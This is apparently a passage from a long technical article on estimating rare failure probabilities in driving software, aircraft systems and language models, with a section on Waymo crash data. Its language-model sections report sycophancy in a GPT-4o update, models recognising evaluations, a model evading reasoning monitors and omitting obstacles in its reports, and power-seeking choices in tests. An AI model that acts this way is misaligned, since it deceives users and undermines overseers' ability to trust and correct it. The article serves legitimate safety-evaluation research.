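The full description missed nearly all of the failure probability every time, so a tester relying on it would have judged each system about a thousand times safer than it was. The low-rank version was accurate on the first four systems. For the spring in 200 dimensions, its estimates varied by about 3% with 30,000 runs. Plain sampling would have needed about 1.1 million runs to match that.

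The F-16 result is much weaker. A ground-collision avoidance system has to level the wings and pull up while its angle sensors drift. The low-rank method used 69,000 runs and underestimated the failure probability by half on average, and its estimates varied widely between repetitions. Plain sampling with 69,000 runs would have produced about 42 failures and had a typical error of about 15%, so it would have been the better method. The low-rank proposals did find both ways for the aircraft to fail, stalling and hitting the ground, whereas the full-description proposals found only stalls.

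### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids having to guess a good proposal. It treats a rare event as a chain of likelier ones. The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but each toss, given that all the earlier ones came up heads, has a chance of one half. Zuev writes the general rule as

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last step before it)

where each F is a less demanding version of the failure that contains the next one. For a car, F₁ could be passing within 3 metres of a pedestrian and F₂ passing within 2 metres.

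The tester doesn't have to choose these distances in advance:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and rank them by how close the car came to a collision.
2. Keep the closest 100. The distance that separates them from the rest defines F₁, which has a probability of about 0.1.
3. Change each of the 100 slightly at random, accept or reject the changes so that likely values stay likely, and discard any new scenario that falls outside F₁. Repeat until there are 1,000 scenarios inside F₁.
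4. Rank these, keep the closest 100, and continue until a tenth or more of the scenarios are real collisions.

If p is 10^-6, this takes six factors of 0.1 and about 5,500 runs. The relative error would be about 23% if the runs were independent, but it is larger in practice because each new scenario is a variation on an old one. Keeping a tenth at each step is a compromise. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends a share between 0.1 and 0.3, because a much smaller share would make every step a rare-event problem and a much larger one would require too many steps.

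The method needs a score that gets worse as the system gets closer to failing. Suppose a car brakes well for every pedestrian except those in one green coat. Close calls with other pedestrians do not lead the search towards the coat. Kruse and colleagues also warn that this kind of step-by-step sampling can need many iterations to find every type of failure.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling and subset simulation estimate a probability. Adaptive stress testing only finds examples of failures, but it looks for likely ones.

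A learning program, called the agent, disturbs the simulation at every moment, for instance by shifting the vehicle's estimate of another car's position. Warner and colleagues rewarded their agent at each moment with the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it had just chosen, so less likely disturbances earned lower rewards. If the run ended in a collision, the agent received no further reward or penalty. Otherwise, it received a large fixed penalty, plus another that was larger the farther the vehicle had stayed from a collision.

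Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total for a run that ends in a collision measures how likely its series of disturbances was. An agent that learned perfectly would find the most likely path to a collision. But p is the combined probability of all paths to a collision, and the most likely one may account for only a tiny part of it.

### From test tracks to a commercial truck

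Researchers had already used guided simulation to speed up tests of a real car. According to Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, a team there trained the simulated vehicles that surround the tested one. The team removed uneventful driving from the training data and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They drove a real automated car on test tracks and used augmented reality to add the dangerous traffic.

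In July 2026, Warner and colleagues at Stanford tested whether such searches work on the more robust software of a commercial vehicle. They worked with Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company that helped fund the study. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of a truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. A simple driving model from the research literature collided in 40% of plain random runs. The commercial software had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts its failure probability in this scenario below 0.15%.

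After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. The team also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which starts with 500 random noise sequences and keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the car. It trains a generative model on those, draws new sequences from the model, and repeats. This method caused collisions in nine of 300 runs, or 3%. Each collision cost 2 cents in computing with adaptive stress testing and 52 cents with diffusion-based failure sampling.

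Like the win rates against KataGo, the 94.6% does not estimate a failure rate in normal use. Nor does it show that the agent found the most likely collisions. The noise in its collisions was much less probable than the noise in the nine collisions from the other method, and nearly all its collisions followed similar patterns. The nine are more informative because their causes can be separated. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

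Neither search narrowed the range for the truck's failure probability, which is still anywhere from zero to 0.15%, but the engineers learned what kinds of errors cause failures. Warner and colleagues reduced the trained agent's 300 failures to a few typical noise patterns, which caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. The patterns showed that errors in the distance ahead matter more than errors to the side.

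### What testers in industry thought

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing driverless cars to 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker and asked whether the methods would be useful there. One of the papers used subset simulation, and the practitioners said they already used similar techniques. They named the large number of dimensions as the main limitation. Even simple traffic situations need many parameters, and the practitioners found it unclear which ones the published studies had included.

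Their other recurring doubt was about realism. They preferred methods that learn from recorded traffic and questioned two that train an agent to break traffic requirements, because the resulting scenes could be implausible. They doubted that a real camera would ever record some of the pixel changes that fool a network. But they took seriously a test with a misleading pattern printed on a pedestrian's shirt, because they had seen clothing colours make their own system miss people.

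The company also faced more mundane obstacles. Many of its scenarios are recordings that its tools cannot freely alter, and several of the proposed methods link too many components to fit into its existing process.

The carmaker's staff had rated how to argue that testing is complete as one of their two most important questions, but only one of the 17 papers addressed it. The other 16 are about generating dangerous scenarios. Song and colleagues searched only for work on systems in which one network handles everything from camera to steering, so the imbalance may be smaller for other systems. The practitioners also judged the methods from presentations at a single company and did not try them out.

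### The simulator and the road

The same staff gave 4.2 out of 5 to the question of how to show that a simulator is credible. Any probability from a simulator describes the simulated world. Suppose the estimated failure rate is 10^-6, accurate to within 10%, but the simulator doesn't reproduce glare from low sun, which blinds the real car's camera and causes an additional failure once in 100,000 situations. The true rate is then 11 times the estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

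Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, measured how well failures carry over from an easier test to a more faithful one. For driving software, the easier test replayed recorded drives, in which the software's decisions change nothing, and the more faithful test let the software steer in simulation. In the regions where failures occurred, the correlation between the two was only about 0.15, so the replay scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in the simulation scores. For a network that detects vehicles, they compared computer-generated copies of street scenes with the real photographs. There the correlation was about 0.5, so scores on the copies accounted for about 25% of the variation in scores on the photographs.

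Some search methods train a model on a limited number of high-fidelity tests to predict where the next failures are. They then adjust its predictions using scores from a low-fidelity test, in proportion to how well the two kinds of test agree on nearby cases. On street photographs, this adjustment raised the share of real failures that the model recognised from 18% to 49%. It helped little with driving software, where the tests agreed poorly.

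This helps testers find failures, but it does not show that a simulator can accurately estimate how often rare ones occur. Engineers would need about as much real driving as a field trial takes to check directly that a simulator gets a one-in-a-million crash right. They can compare more common events, such as hard braking, but a simulator could reproduce those well and still get crashes wrong.

The truck study does not answer this question, because Warner and colleagues did not compare the simulated collisions with a real truck. They tried to make the sensor errors pessimistic, with a typical error of 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet that specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model scores the error at each moment separately, so it treats a steady error in one direction as extremely improbable, even though a badly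 mounted sensor could produce one. The F-16 simulation of Kruse and colleagues is more realistic in this respect, because each sensor error depends on the one before.

### The right mix of scenarios

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong probability if the scenarios come in the wrong proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have got this figure by importance sampling, weighting each animal by its share of the real population divided by its share of the test.

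Many searches for dangerous driving scenarios skip this step. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. One method placed other cars at random and had them drive at constant speed, and those cars were at fault in all 1,109 resulting accidents. With another method, the other cars were at fault in 151 of 192 accidents. A third method reported 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The rest differed from those four in details that should not have mattered to the tested car.

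Li and colleagues conclude that tests with unavoidable crashes reject cars unfairly. That is right when the aim is to judge a driver's skill, but an estimate of failure probability can still count an unavoidable crash, as long as the crash's weight reflects how rarely real drivers behave in the way that causes it. Their complaint that a careless car can pass easy tests by luck also applies to judging skill but not to estimating failure probability. If the mix of scenarios matches real traffic, the car will be lucky equally often on the road, so lucky passes do not bias the estimate.

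Getting the mix of operating conditions right is the hard part. Wiesbrock proposes describing them as a tree of properties, such as the weather, the curves of a railway line and the signals along it. An expert gives the probability of each value and a rule for how some properties depend on others, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. Dependencies can change these probabilities greatly. Suppose lightning and storms each occur in 1% of hours. If they were independent, they would coincide in 0.01% of hours. But if half of the hours with lightning also have a storm, they coincide in 0.5% of hours, 50 times as often.

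Such a model also lets a tester calculate the failure probability for each group of people. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track (10^-8). The system misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10^-10 and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10^-8. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 10^-8 and the system passes, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock argues that the system should have to meet the target for each group.

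The properties in the tree should be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same for all scenarios in one class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. A tester who has never noticed that some people write sevens with a bar would leave this property out of the tree.

For driving software, the classes may have to be very fine. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots on merging, changing lanes and crossing intersections. Five sometimes passed a difficult version of a scenario but had a safety failure in an easier one, where the other vehicles left more room. One of the five, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference, LMDrive stopped and waited for both to pass.

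## Language models before and after release

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list what its prompts might contain, as testers of driving software can at least do for traffic scenes. Its answers also vary at random, and people use it so heavily that even extremely rare behaviour turns up often.

To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore get a good answer one day and a harmful one the next. A failure set, which sorts inputs into those that fail and those that do not, cannot describe this. Instead, each prompt x has its own probability e(x) of producing a failure, and the failure probability in real use is

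p = Σ Q(x) × e(x), where the sum runs over all prompts x

and Q(x) is again the probability that the prompt x turns up.

People send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At a billion answers a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion occurs once a day on average. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take three billion test answers without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries.

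### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues gave five small, openly available models 313 requests for harmful help, without using any trick to get past the models' training to refuse. They first took one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely token at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another trained model judged which answers were harmful.

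| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got only a few answers, but to more requests when each got 1,000.

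Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. Angell and colleagues accept that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. Its error rate is probably lower, since it flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo, but the rate may differ between models.

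### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to predict what would happen over tens of thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. They call e(x) the elicitation probability of a query. Their method extrapolates from the highest values in the test:

1. Draw m queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries in real use.
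2. Measure e(x) for each, either by drawing many answers or by calculating the probability of particular words directly.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e(x)). The score rises with the probability and spreads out tiny values that would otherwise all look like zero.
4. Take the ten highest scores. The highest marks the top 1/m of queries, the next the top 2/m, and so on.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of queries at or above the score) = aψ + b.
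6. For n queries in real use, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
7. Convert the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

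On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^-6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^-4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10^-2.67 (0.2%) at 10,000 queries, and once more gives 10^-1.78 (1.7%) at 100,000. A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure, but 100,000 queries would typically include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

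Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a revealing keyword within it.

They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. The table compares the errors of these forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. It gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or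 too low.

| Quantity | Test queries | Error, Gumbel method | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 100 to 1,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 1,000 | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | 20 | 320 |

The typical error in the forecasts of worst-query risk was large, a factor of 50, but a few very bad forecasts account for much of it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

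In a more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword. Forecasts of the risk from the worst query were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three out of four cases, they correctly predicted whether that risk would exceed 50%.

The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make Claude choose an undesirable action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

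These experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on the method's logarithmic scale, although Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so as the extrapolation grew.

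The fitted line also reflects only the kinds of query in the test. Suppose one query in a million is of a different kind, on which the model usually fails, as the digit reader does on barred sevens. A thousand test queries will almost certainly include none of these, so the ten highest scores will not reflect them. Jones and colleagues assume that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and do not study what happens when they don't.

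### Estimating a single rare output

In an earlier, narrower study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a small model rank one particular token highest. They chose tokens for which this probability lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss the event.

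Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the search, gave the best estimates. A second approach, which does not search for failing inputs, records the model's internal state on each of the 65,536 inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial states that produce the token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

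Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because searching is sometimes hopeless. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

The setting was far from that of a commercial chatbot. The models had at most four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens. A developer worried about a single token could also filter it out.

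Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no example and estimates zero, while recombining internal states tends to overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton adjusted their raw estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester of a real system would not have.

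Parulekar and Liu instead applied a form of subset simulation to the model's internal states, moving towards the rare output through a series of easier thresholds. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, recombination could do better because its errors are usually overestimates, so an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

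Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling from single tokens to whole answers. They drew answers from a copy of the model that they had altered to give harmful answers more often, then weighted the answers to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a closed model. Both sets of estimates also relied on the same judge, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge was accurate.

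Estimates that needed less computation let researchers test how much the wording of a request matters. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases for each of 309 requests, without trying to make the requests more effective. Many paraphrases changed the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for another prompt with the same meaning.

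Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst-query risk in the remaining 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but this task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both parts.

### The flattering update of April 2025

All these methods forecast behaviours that testers have already decided to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

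A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company had checked. Fixed test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users, but also high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update.

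OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who talk with each new model before launch reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, two days after the full release, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

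A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The change affected how the model ordinarily responded, so the trial users had presumably seen it often. The trial lacked an oracle that counted flattery as a failure. User ratings could not serve as one, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and the trial judged the result by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to pass.

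OpenAI initially judged that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had made the model sycophantic when combined. After the reversal, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

An AI service can also get worse even when the network's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude.

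| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A wrong setting occasionally produced out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A faulty shortcut sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

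Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tries them on small groups of users first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task.

The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where a model without the fault gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points either way. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model failed all of them, the score would fall by about 0.6 points, about half the variation from chance. A benchmark run on other servers would not show the fault at all.

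On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a bad experience while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

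The shortcut fault was even harder to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it could come and go when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. In effect, the system's input included the other work on the server, which test prompts do not control. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the fix in August, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

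Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's server change. The routing fault lasted 30 days before the main fix, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the whole incident as resolved on 17 September. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

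### When a model recognises a test

The faults described so far did not depend on whether anyone was testing. But a language model can detect clues that a prompt belongs to a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves differently when those clues are present, its test results no longer predict its behaviour in use.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Then only (1 − r) × n of n clean tests are evidence about real use, and the bound on the failure probability rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r) × n). If r is 90%, 10,000 clean tests give the same bound as 1,000 would if the model recognised none of them, and if r is 100%, they provide no evidence about real use. Testers don't know r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. A high r does not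 show that a model is unsafe, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026 and found more frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested. According to the AI news publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI similarly concedes that an absence of observed failures in its own tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

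Test results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the model also reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but that improvement could come from better behaviour or from better recognition of the simulation. Failures are easier to interpret. In two tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, which is not reassuring even if it recognised the tests.

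One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study by OpenAI, takes past conversations with identifying details removed, cuts them off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next reply. The researchers count undesirable replies to forecast how common they will be, then check the forecast after release. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour across about 1.3 million conversations. In the study of GPT-5.4, some categories later became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare. The method had correctly forecast a rise or a fall in 92% of these cases, while forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were right in only 54%. In these tests, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use.

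Replaying conversations still cannot rule out very rare behaviour. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been replayed on one model and a behaviour had never appeared, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 2,300 cases a day for a model giving a billion answers a day. The old conversations also cannot show how people will respond to the new model or what new tasks they will give it. The method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, because the tester must also recreate the files and websites that the model would act on.

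METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined how much such evidence can establish. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October, it reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the case for low risk gets weaker as the models become more capable, even if the test results stay the same.

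### Monitoring real use

Supporters of monitoring can reply that developers don't have to settle everything before release. Real use supplies the right mix of prompts, in numbers no test can match, and would expose a model that behaves well only in tests. Two days of public use revealed the flattery that OpenAI's release tests had missed. Jones and colleagues propose applying their forecasts to live traffic. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk. Updating the forecasts continually would also make them less vulnerable to changes in what users ask.

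This is a good answer for common faults whose harm a company can undo. It is weaker for rare ones, because the monitor has to recognise them. Suppose an automatic monitor reads a billion answers a day and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It raises a million false alarms a day, and a failure that occurs once in a billion answers adds, on average, one correct alarm. Stricter monitors raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures. METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version of its October review.

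Monitoring also works only after the model has acted, unless it can block the action in time. Flattering answers do limited harm before someone notices the pattern. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Misusing that ability even once could do lasting damage before anyone reads the log.

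## The road record of driverless taxis

Trained networks also drive taxis, where a single failure can kill somebody before anyone can step in. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Waymo reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 242 million of those miles were in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to compare the taxis with human drivers on most kinds of crash. Over the same miles, the taxis failed in ways that Waymo's checks before release had missed.

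### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that operators of driverless cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The result is the number of crashes that average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

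The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each reduction, accounting for chance variation in Waymo's count.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
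| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The range for serious crashes covers the long-run averages consistent with a count of three. An average of 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would give a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and an average of 0.6 would give a 2.5% chance of three or more. These averages are 15% and 1% of the 58 expected crashes, which means reductions of 85% and 99%. The human figures are based on billions of miles, so they add almost no chance variation.

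Results from single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles around Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance there, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a clean record about 15% of the time.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's taxis had 15 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear collisions with injuries, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these make up almost half of all their injury crashes. A car can do more to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead than to avoid being hit from behind.

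### A separate count by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the same reports to NHTSA but used a different method. Until 2025, operators had to report any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, but human drivers often don't report crashes that do real damage. Comparing the two sets of records directly would make the taxis look far worse than they are.

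The researchers therefore read the description of every incident. They reduced 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They accepted an answer if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver.

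Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

This result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers counted. Their sample contained 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear cases gives 0.5. Neither rate is a fair comparison with human drivers.

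Some of the reports mention police involvement, which allows a partial check. Across all companies, police involvement was mentioned for 68% of the incidents coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents, more than the 64 the researchers counted. The rate would then be about 1.7 per million miles, still less than half the human rate.

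In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and the study itself differ on whether this is 3% or 4% higher because of rounding. The difference means little because the Austin rate comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own comparison, had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

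### How good the human drivers are

The two comparisons use very different human benchmarks. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo, unlike IIHS, adds an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes. Adding these to the IIHS benchmark would raise it only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must have other causes. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis work, whereas the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. IIHS also had to match many Californian crashes to areas by city name, because the records lacked coordinates.

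Even with the least favourable figure from each source, Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own count, which includes any alleged injury, is 0.67 per million miles across all its cities. The human rate in the IIHS data, with no allowance for unreported crashes, is 1.49. On these figures, Waymo has 55% fewer injury crashes overall and 47% fewer in San Francisco. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage much more than chance does.

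Another objection is that average human driving is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA made this complaint in a 2026 headline, *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar*. The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. That is a fair reason for using the average, though a regulator could still reasonably ask a fleet to do more than narrowly beat it.

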